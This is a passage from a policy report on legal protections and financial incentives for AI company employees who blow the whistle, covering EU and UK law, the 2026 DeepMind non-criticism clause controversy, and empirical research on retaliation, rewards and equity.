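These duties greatly help the engineer who finds that a model is useful to people making biological weapons. If her managers release it in Europe without adequate safeguards, they may be breaking the AI Act, so she can report a violation as well as a danger. The company could argue that its safeguards were adequate, but she would need only reasonable grounds to believe otherwise.

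National law could still leave a gap in protection. The Directive lists the EU laws it covers in an annex, but the AI Act is not in that annex and instead applies the Directive through its own Article 87. Germany's statute also lists the laws it covers. An employer could argue that such a statute does not protect someone who reports a breach of the AI Act until parliament adds the Act to the list. This argument should often fail, because national courts must interpret their own law to fit EU law where the wording allows, but an employee in Germany would be wise to check the list before reporting.

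### Reporting to the AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Its reporting tool is open to people "professionally connected" to the companies it oversees, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can send documents anonymously in any EU language, then use a secure inbox to follow the case and answer questions. The breaches they can report include prohibited uses of AI and failures by developers of general-purpose models, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

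The AI Office's two other complaint routes require the complainant's name, according to PPC Land. According to eucrim, the AI Office should tell a whistleblower within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what it is doing about the report. The Directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same terms as those who report to a national regulator. If an employer works out who sent an anonymous report, the sender is still protected.

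The AI Office can fine an AI company for breaking the act, but a whistleblower cannot use the tool to recover lost pay and must go to a national court instead.

An engineer in San Francisco could apparently use the tool too, if her company sells its models in Europe. But she probably could not bring a European retaliation claim, and California's section 1102.5 does not cover breaches of European law, so her main protection would be anonymity.

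### The Employment Rights Act

The United Kingdom left the EU before the Directive's deadline and never adopted it. Its own rules come from the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added them to the Employment Rights Act 1996.

According to HCR Law's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026), a worker is protected only if she reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and shows a listed kind of wrongdoing, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health and safety. Stephenson Harwood's *The UK Government's New Consultation On Whistleblowing* (2026) explains that tribunals judge the public interest partly by how many people the problem affects and how serious it is. A disclosure that a model helps people make weapons should easily meet the public interest test.

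The danger need not be illegal, so a London engineer who warns her manager about such a model has a protection that most American law lacks. It is less clear whether the act covers a disaster that is possible but improbable. The act covers a danger that exists now or is "likely", and in *Kraus v Penna* (2003) an appeal tribunal held that "likely" means more probable than not. If the engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that the model's release will lead to mass deaths, the company could argue that this isn't likely. She could reply that exposing the public to a 5% risk of mass death already endangers them. That seems the better reading, but no leading case has applied the act to a risk of this kind.

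An employer must not subject a worker to any "detriment" because of a protected disclosure. The worker wins if the disclosure had more than a trivial influence on the employer's decision, a test close to the American "contributing factor" test. An employee who claims unfair dismissal wins only if the disclosure was the main reason for the dismissal. Legal 500's *What The Government's Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026) notes that this claim requires no minimum service and that the usual cap on compensation does not apply.

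In *Woodward v Abbey National* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that the act also protects people whose former employer punishes them after they leave.

A dismissed employee can ask for "interim relief" within seven days, which is very little time to prepare the application. If she has a good chance of winning, the tribunal can order the employer to reinstate her or keep paying her until it decides the case. Under the act, such an order also covers other benefits of the job, so she could argue that her shares should keep vesting in the meantime. For an AI engineer, those shares could be worth more than her salary.

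### Shares and bonuses in British cases

No leading British ruling seems to address a whistleblower's unvested shares, but older cases suggest how a tribunal might treat them. In *Leonard v Strathclyde Buses* (1998), workers had to sell their shares in the company when it unfairly dismissed them. A takeover later made the shares much more valuable, and Scotland's highest civil court allowed the workers compensation for the gain they had missed. A dismissed AI engineer could use the same reasoning to claim compensation for shares that rose in value after she lost them.

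A withheld bonus can be a detriment even if the contract lets the employer decide whether to pay one. The worker still needs evidence of what she would have received, such as the bonuses paid to comparable colleagues.

An ordinary contract claim is weaker than a statutory one. In *Micklefield v SAC Technology* (1990), a company dismissed a director days before he could exercise his share options. He recovered nothing for them because a clause in the option scheme waived any such claim. Many share plans have similar clauses. These should not defeat a whistleblower's statutory claim, because the Employment Rights Act voids most agreements that exclude claims under it.

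Deciding whom to sue is harder. British law forbids retaliation by the worker's employer, her colleagues and the employer's agents. If a British subsidiary employs the engineer and its American parent cancels her shares, the parent can argue that it is none of these. She would have to show that the parent acted as the employer's agent, or that a manager in London caused the cancellation, for instance by reporting that she had left for misconduct. The Directive's wording better suits the way AI companies pay their staff.

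Managers can also be personally liable for retaliation. In *Timis v Osipov* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that two directors were liable for the losses a chief executive suffered when they had him dismissed for whistleblowing. The tribunal had awarded him more than £1.7 million.

British courts have stopped American parent companies from pursuing staff in American courts. In *Petter v EMC* (2015), an American company sued a former employee of its British subsidiary after he joined a competitor, seeking to take back share awards through a Massachusetts court. His agreement named Massachusetts as the place for disputes, but the Court of Appeal ordered the company to drop the case there because employees in England are entitled to have such claims heard in English courts. The ruling helps employees less if the parent company can cancel the shares itself.

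### Going to the press

The Directive protects someone who goes public if she has reported to a regulator and it has not taken appropriate action, usually within three months. She can go public without first reporting to a regulator if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that reporting to one would bring retaliation or achieve little.

In Britain, an engineer who goes public is protected only if she reasonably believes that her information is substantially true, is not acting for personal gain, and acts reasonably. She usually also needs a specific reason for going public, such as having already told her employer. The rules are looser for an "exceptionally serious" failure, but *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, the British government's guidance for regulators, notes that the law does not define the phrase. A tribunal decides case by case,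 so she learns whether she was protected only after she has gone public.

| What the engineer tells a newspaper | Main US laws for private-sector staff | EU Directive | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breach of law, before telling anyone else, with no urgent danger | No protection | Usually none | Rarely protected |
| A breach of law that a regulator has ignored for six months | No protection | Protected | Probably protected |
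| A breach of law that puts the public in imminent danger | No protection | Protected | Probably protected |
| A serious danger that breaks no law | No protection | None, unless it defeats a rule's purpose | Possibly protected |

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not change the American column. Gitau and colleagues' proposed amendment to it would bring American law close to the Directive, and would go further than the Directive on dangers that break no law.

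### Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer there, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. She also said that, in principle, she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life.

Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, had resigned earlier that month, also over Google's military work. On the day of Liguori's interview, he published the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Kirsch said he had raised the problem through a formal protected disclosure in September and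 that nothing had changed.

Other British staff then checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". One staff member told the Washington Post that speaking publicly is often "the only way that people find out" about harm from AI, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

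On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Four days later a spokesperson said that Google's terms for new hires no longer restricted criticism of the company after they leave. Google did not say whether it would amend existing contracts. New hires may still have to avoid disparaging the company while they work there.

The clause exposed Liguori and Kirsch to a lawsuit, but none of the reports mentions any pay that depended on it. OpenAI's agreements, by contrast, had put vested equity at risk until the company changed its policy in 2024. Google's staff receive shares in Alphabet, which are publicly traded, so those who leave can sell their vested shares without Google's permission. Liguori and Kirsch gave up any unvested shares by resigning, but they would normally have lost those whatever they said afterwards.

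### Why an unenforceable clause can still deter

Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act voids any term in a worker's agreement with her employer to the extent that it would stop her from making a protected disclosure. It applies even if the contract doesn't mention it, so Google's clause could not lawfully stop a researcher from reporting a dangerous model to a regulator. But the rest of the clause still applies, and section 43J doesn't protect someone who criticises Google's strategy or its choice of customers.

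Liguori's interview shows how hard it can be to tell whether the law protects a statement. A moral objection to military contracts is not a protected disclosure. What she said might be one if she reasonably believed the contracts were endangering people, but she would also have to meet the conditions for going to the press. Most people would need a lawyer to work out whether they were protected, and many would decide to keep quiet.

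Even a strong case can be expensive to defend. Suppose Google sues a former engineer for criticising it. She has a 90% chance of winning, and each side spends £200,000. English courts usually make the loser pay most of the winner's costs, say 70%. She would be £60,000 out of pocket if she won, and would pay £340,000 plus any damages if she lost. On average the lawsuit would cost her at least £88,000, and she gains nothing personally from speaking. Google would probably struggle to prove that her criticism had caused it a loss, and might never sue, but she cannot be sure of that before she speaks.

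A DeepMind employee who doubted that the clause was enforceable made a similar point to the Washington Post, saying its purpose must then be "to basically intimidate people". This may be too harsh, since companies often reuse old templates without thinking about them, and some staff did not notice the clause until Liguori mentioned it. The clause does not deter people who have forgotten it, but it becomes a deterrent when someone who is thinking of speaking out rereads her contract.

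The executive's assurance removes much, but not all, of that deterrent. A court might hold Google to it, just as one might hold OpenAI to its promises, but people who had already left may not have received the internal message, and Google could withdraw the assurance for the future. Amending the contracts would take Google little effort and would settle the question.

British law gives Google no strong reason to do so. Section 43J, unlike the SEC's rule and the Directive, carries no penalty, so an employer that uses an unlawful clause risks little more than being unable to enforce it.

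### The British consultation

The British government opened a consultation on whistleblowing law on 12 October 2026, nine days before Liguori's interview. It runs until 8 January 2027. Littler Mendelson's *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026) reports that the government expects to respond in 2027 and has not yet confirmed any changes.

According to Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026), one question is whether the present list of wrongdoing covers the risks of AI, including those to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure. The category of danger to health and safety already covers many of these. The most useful change would be to protect reports of a serious risk even if the harm is unlikely, which would resolve the difficulty with *Kraus*. A new AI category that kept the word "likely" might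 add little.

Several other proposals could help AI staff:

- Employees would have 14 days rather than seven to apply for interim relief.
- Someone who reports to a regulator would no longer have to believe that her information is "substantially true".
- Some self-employed people might gain protection. This could cover a contractor who tests models, because the present rules exclude most self-employed people, according to *Whistleblowing guidance for employers*, another government guide.
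- Private employers with at least 50 staff might have to set up whistleblowing procedures or face civil penalties. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Regime* (2026) notes that the procedures could follow Ireland's version of the EU rules.

British workers who report outside their company also have to choose among more than 90 official recipients, known as prescribed persons. Some campaigners want a single Office of the Whistleblower to direct reports to the right one. The government doubts that this is necessary and prefers an AI-assisted tool that would help workers choose. An engineer might reasonably hesitate to enter secret test results into such a tool.

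The government also supports rewards for people who report economic crime to the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud and bribery. The money would come out of the company's penalty, and HCR Law reports that comparable schemes typically pay 10 to 30%. If an AI company paid a £50 million penalty for defrauding investors, the person who exposed the fraud might receive £5 million to £15 million, enough to replace a large loss of equity. Recipients would not need to be workers or live in Britain. But someone who warned of a dangerous model without evidence of an economic crime would receive nothing.

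Neither Withers nor Littler Mendelson lists any proposal to penalise employers for clauses like Google's. The DeepMind protest took place while the consultation was open, so the government could add such a proposal before it responds.

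## Evidence on whether pay keeps employees silent

Much of the case for protecting a whistleblower's shares and severance assumes that people with a lot to lose keep quiet. Economists have tested parts of this assumption in other industries and have good evidence that people report more problems when dismissal would cost them less, or when a report might earn them money. The evidence that companies can keep employees quiet by giving them shares is weaker, and nobody seems to have measured either effect among AI staff.

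### Stock options at companies accused of false accounting

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines whether companies give ordinary staff more stock options while publishing false accounts. Staff with options gain while false accounts keep the share price up, and lose when somebody exposes the false accounts.

The sample came from a Stanford database of shareholder lawsuits. It contained 784 cases filed between 1996 and 2011 against 663 companies, covering 1,243 years of alleged violations, according to Columbia Business School (2016), where Rajgopal teaches. The control group was every other company in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, that had no alleged violation. For each company, Call and colleagues measured the options granted to ordinary staff as a percentage of all its shares. Posner (2016) gives the averages:

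| Companies and period | Options granted to ordinary staff |
|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the alleged violation | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, during it | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, after its exposure | 1.67% |
| Control companies | 1.62% |
| Accused companies where an employee blew the whistle, during the violation | 1.37% |
| Accused companies where no employee did, during the violation | 2.44% |

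Accused companies where nobody blew the whistle thus granted 78% more options than those where somebody did. (Both averages are below 2.49%, so this comparison must use a slightly different sample or method of averaging.) Staff at the companies without a whistleblower had also accumulated more options, equal to 6.14% of shares, compared with 3.47% at the others.

Call and colleagues concluded that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving employees a reason to keep quiet. In Columbia's press release, Rajgopal said that even a small increase in stock-based incentives can make an employee less likely to report. The paper is more cautious, calling the evidence "circumstantial" because the researchers could not observe why anyone had spoken up or stayed silent.

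### What else could produce the pattern

In a published discussion of the paper, Sloan (2016) agreed that the evidence was circumstantial and found it "puzzling in several respects". He wanted further research to rule out other explanations, several of which are plausible.

Timing is one possible reason that companies accused of misreporting granted more options during the alleged misreporting than afterward. Technology companies granted many options in the late 1990s, and shareholders sued many of them after the market crashed in 2000. Companies then cut back on options, especially once new accounting rules required them to count options as an expense. A company accused of misreporting in 1999 would probably have granted fewer options in 2006 even if it had never wanted to silence anyone. Researchers can adjust for the year and the industry, but not for every difference between companies.

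Employees may also have believed the false accounts. A company that overstates its profits looks successful to its own staff, who may be glad to accept stock options and may have no suspicions to report.

The gap in option grants between companies with and without whistleblowers could come from the rewards available in some industries. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where the government is a big customer, but only 14% in other industries. If health care companies also grant fewer options than software companies, companies with whistleblowers will have fewer options on average, even if options silence nobody. Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More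 Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud*, reported that only about 10% of the companies in Call and colleagues' sample had a whistleblower. That is roughly 66 companies, so a few unusual ones could affect the average.

The amounts also look too small to buy much silence. At a company worth $5 billion with 10,000 employees, the difference between holdings of 6.14% and 3.47% comes to options on about $13,400 of shares per employee. Dyck and colleagues found that share prices fell by about 20% on average when a fraud came to light, so the average employee would lose at most $2,700 on those options. Senior staff probably hold more than the average and are more likely to know about a fraud, so their incentive to stay silent could be much stronger.

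An AI engineer could lose far more by being dismissed. Call and colleagues studied a different loss, the one that everyone with options suffers when the share price falls. They had no data on vesting, so they could not study cases where a company dismisses one employee and she alone forfeits $1.7 million. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about the threat that most concerns AI whistleblowers.

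### Experiments on shares and reporting

In an experiment, researchers can control what each person stands to lose. For their working paper *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson recruited 211 people who had received stock options, most of them managers or executives. Participants read about a department manager who discovers that a more senior manager is inflating profits by recording ordinary expenses as assets. Options make up about 80% of the department manager's pay.

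Scheetz and colleagues varied whether the first quarter of the stock options would vest the next day or in four years, and whether the options let the holder buy shares worth $30 for $20 or for $40. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline.

People told that the options were valuable and about to vest were the most willing to report, with an average of 6.04, even though they had the most money within reach. The average across all versions was 5.69, against 5.85 in a comparison group of 216 salaried employees. The difference was not statistically significant, and Scheetz and colleagues took this as support for Sloan.

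The experiment is weak evidence that equity does no harm. In the comparison group, 57% had held stock options, which weakens the comparison. The hotline was anonymous, so participants had less reason to fear dismissal, and they risked nothing by saying they would report an imaginary fraud.

Many participants also planned to protect their money first. Among those told that options were about to vest, 65% said they would sell their stock if they discovered the fraud, and most of those asked knew that this was insider trading. Real employees may do something similar. *When Employers Speak Up*, a set of 2026 conference slides, cites research finding that employees reduce their shareholdings while their company is misstating its accounts. An engineer at OpenAI mostly can't sell before she reports, so she may have a stronger reason to stay silent than these participants did.

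*The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) compared how restricted stock, which the holder cannot sell for a period, and unrestricted stock affected managers' decisions, both with and without a large reward for reporting. When a large reward was available, restricted stock made managers more likely to blow the whistle. Without one, restricted stock could make a whistleblowing system less effective.

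A plausible reason is that a manager with restricted stock cannot sell early to avoid a fall in its price. She can hope nobody discovers the fraud, or report it and accept the loss. A large reward makes reporting the better choice, but without one she does better if the fraud stays hidden.

AI companies' RSUs are more like restricted stock than options, and someone who reports a danger that breaks no law generally can't claim a reward. If the result applies outside accounting fraud, AI staff are in the worse of the two situations. Staff at private companies may be even more reluctant to speak up. *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2021) notes earlier research finding that they are less likely to blow the whistle than staff at public companies.

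### When losing a job costs less

Stronger evidence comes from a study of large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2020). After an increase, employees sent more complaints to the workplace safety regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the extra complaints were not all frivolous. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

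These results are more convincing than those of the options study because the employer did not choose the size of the benefit. They suggest that some people who know about a hazard stay silent because they can't afford to lose their jobs, and that a modest amount of money can persuade them to speak up.

The same amount would make little difference to an AI engineer. California has long capped unemployment benefits at $450 a week, or $11,700 over the usual maximum of 26 weeks. An engineer on a salary of $280,000 earns that total in about two weeks. She may well respond to money in the same way as a factory worker, but she would need much more of it to fall back on.

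### How often whistleblowers suffer retaliation

Estimates of retaliation range from just over half of whistleblowers to more than four-fifths, partly because researchers chose their samples so differently.

| Researchers | People counted | Share reporting retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | 17 named employees who exposed fraud at large companies | 82% |
| Dey and colleagues | 897 employees who complained internally and later sued under the False Claims Act | About 80% |
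| Beri and Baker | 30 notable whistleblowers | 57–67% |

Dyck and colleagues began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They kept only suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed cases that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 alleged frauds. They then read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had first exposed the fraud.

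Employees exposed 27 of the frauds, anonymously in 10 cases. Of the 17 employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been dismissed, had resigned under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. With so few people, one different case would change the figure by six percentage points.

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) covers a much larger sample of 897 employees. In their lawsuits, 37% alleged dismissal, 16% harassment, 10% threats and 6% demotion. The sample leaves out employees whose companies fixed the problem and thanked them, since they would have had little reason to sue.

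The long-term losses were smaller than one might expect from these numbers. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with similar employees at the same companies and estimated that the whistleblowers' income was 7.3 to 8.6% lower afterwards, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year. They add in their summary, *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, that ordinary staff bore most of this cost. But they estimated each person's income from the typical income in her neighbourhood, so their method would record no loss for an engineer who lost $1 million in shares and stayed in the same house.

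*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and from the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, and 43% involved government bodies. At least 17 of the 30 people (57%) suffered retaliation, and the evidence was unclear for another three, so the share could be as high as 67%. Harassment was the most common form, followed by unjust dismissal.

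Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 43% of the whistleblowers in the sample from reporting. The true figure could be as high as 83%, because Beri and Baker could not tell in 12 cases whether it had. Everyone in the sample eventually reported, so the study can't measure how many other people the same fear silenced.

Lists of famous cases can greatly exaggerate how common retaliation is, because a ruined career makes a better news story. Suppose 100 people report problems and 20 suffer retaliation. If half of those 20 become famous, but only four of the other 80 do, 71% of the famous whistleblowers will have suffered retaliation, compared with 20% of everyone who reported a problem. Such lists are also less likely to include anonymous whistleblowers, who are harder to punish.

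Samples of whistleblowers can also make reporting look safer than it is. As Dyck and colleagues point out, people come forward when they expect to gain more than they lose. Those who expected to lose the most stayed silent, so the data omit the losses they would have suffered. None of the studies cited here can therefore be used to estimate how likely an engineer is to suffer retaliation if she reports a problem to her manager.

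### Contracts that discourage reports

Research on silencing clauses mostly measures how common the clauses are, not how many people they keep silent. The legal scholar Richard Moberly examined how common confidentiality provisions are in settlement agreements. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Expert QA SEC Scrutiny of Employment Agreements and Policies* counts 21 SEC cases under Rule 21F-17 by December 2023, including five in 2023.

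The number of SEC cases depends on how actively the agency looks for bad contracts, so it would rise if the SEC hired more investigators, even if no more employees were staying silent. The cases show that the clauses discouraged employees at NeuStar and D. E. Shaw, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens.

### Do rewards produce more reports?

Dey and colleagues also tested the effect of rewards. Between 1994 and 2012, three appeals court rulings raised the rewards whistleblowers could expect under the False Claims Act in some parts of the United States. Whistleblowers there then filed 6.9% more lawsuits than they otherwise would have. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, and slightly more cases ended in a settlement, which suggests that the extra lawsuits were not weak. Employees were no less likely to raise the problem inside the company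 first.

The high share of health care frauds that employees exposed also suggests that rewards work. By contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protections had any effect. Their 27 employee cases are too few to prove that the protections were useless, but it is reasonable to doubt that a right to sue is enough on its own.

Whistleblowers rarely act only for money. Beri and Baker judged that at least 87% of the whistleblowers they studied acted partly for moral reasons, and only four had used a legal process that could have paid them. A reward may matter most to someone who already wants to report but can't afford the financial consequences.

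### Rewards compared with an AI engineer's equity

Dey and colleagues estimate that the average False Claims Act whistleblower could expect about $140,000. They multiplied an 18.5% chance of a settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a typical whistleblower's share of 20%. The money arrived an average of four years after filing. That is almost three years' pay for a typical American employee, but about three months' pay for the median Anthropic engineer.

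A few whistleblowers receive far more. Three in Dyck and colleagues' sample collected $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after waiting between five and ten years. The SEC's awards can also be large, but it rewarded only 47 people in the 2024 financial year, when it received about 24,980 tips, according to Beri and Baker. That ratio understates a good tip's chance of an award, because many tips are worthless and awards often relate to reports from earlier years.

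Suppose an engineer expects to forfeit $1.7 million in unvested shares if she reports a securities fraud. If she has an 18.5% chance of an award, the award would have to be about $9.2 million for her to break even on average. The SEC awards whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects, so the company would have to pay between $31 million and $92 million. She might keep her job or win compensation for retaliation, which would lower these figures, but she would also have to wait years for the money, which would raise them.

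Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than 10 to 30% of penalties, unless the penalties are large enough to make those percentages attractive. They cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Even a 30% award would match such a bonus only if the penalty exceeded $333 million.

California's SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, and even a 30% share of its $1 million maximum fine would be only $300,000. The revenue-based fines that Gitau and colleagues propose for the federal bill would be a better basis for rewards. A 10% to 30% share of a $50 million fine, for example, would be $5 million to $15 million.

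Larger rewards could have a downside. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a theoretical model in which managers who discover a defect decide whether to tell a worker, who might fix it or report it. If the reward for reporting is too large, managers keep the defect to themselves, and it may never be fixed. AI companies could respond similarly by letting fewer people see safety test results. But this is a prediction from a model, and there is no sign in Dey and colleagues' data that the increases they studied made whistleblowing less effective.

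### Grants for legal help

A grant for legal help can reach an employee before she reports anything, when she most needs advice, but it is unlikely to replace much equity. A $50,000 grant would pay for 100 hours of a lawyer's time at $500 an hour. The grant would equal about 3% of the engineer's $1.7 million, and it would not finance a long lawsuit like the Van Asdales', for which their lawyers received $2.4 million.

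But 100 hours is plenty to find out whether a law protects her report, whether she should write to the SEC first and which documents she can safely take. She could lose the whole claim by getting any of these wrong, so early advice may be worth much more than it costs. Grants are particularly useful to someone who wants to report a danger that breaks no law. Lawyers often take fraud cases in return for a share of the award, but a report like this would bring no award to share.

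### What researchers know about AI staff

Company filings and leaked contracts show a lot about AI companies' pay and some of the conditions attached to it, but not how many employees have seen a serious problem, how many reported it or how many suffered for reporting it.

The evidence on attitudes is mostly anecdotal. According to *Call on AI Companies*, one anonymous insider told AIWI that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". This is one person's expectation, but if it is typical, staff may worry more about a smaller bonus or a missed share sale than about dismissal. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a policy brief, says that anonymous surveys have found AI employees to be afraid of retaliation. Such surveys cannot establish that fear stopped anyone from reporting something.

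According to its website, AIWI was running an anonymous survey of staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI in mid-2026 and planned to publish a report. Because participants volunteer, the results may overrepresent people with grievances and miss those most afraid to answer. Companies can also make such research harder. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that one company served AIWI with a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign aimed at the company's employees.

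The most relevant evidence on record is how OpenAI's departing staff behaved before May 2024. Most signed the exit agreement when their vested equity was at risk, though Daniel Kokotajlo refused. This is good evidence that the threat led people to sign, but weaker evidence that it suppressed warnings, because many of those who signed may have had nothing alarming to say.

Evidence from other industries makes it likely that the fear of losing equity silences some AI staff, but it gives no basis for estimating how many. AI staff have much more to lose than the people in these studies, which could make them more likely to stay silent. But many can find another well-paid job quickly, and some are already rich, which could make them more willing to speak up.

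Money from shares an engineer has already sold may even make it easier for her to speak. With $2 million in the bank, she could live for years without a salary, much as unemployment benefits support a dismissed factory worker for a few months. A colleague with $2 million in unvested shares can't live on them and would lose them if the company dismissed him. Wealth could therefore make employees more or less willing to speak, depending on how much of it the company still controls.
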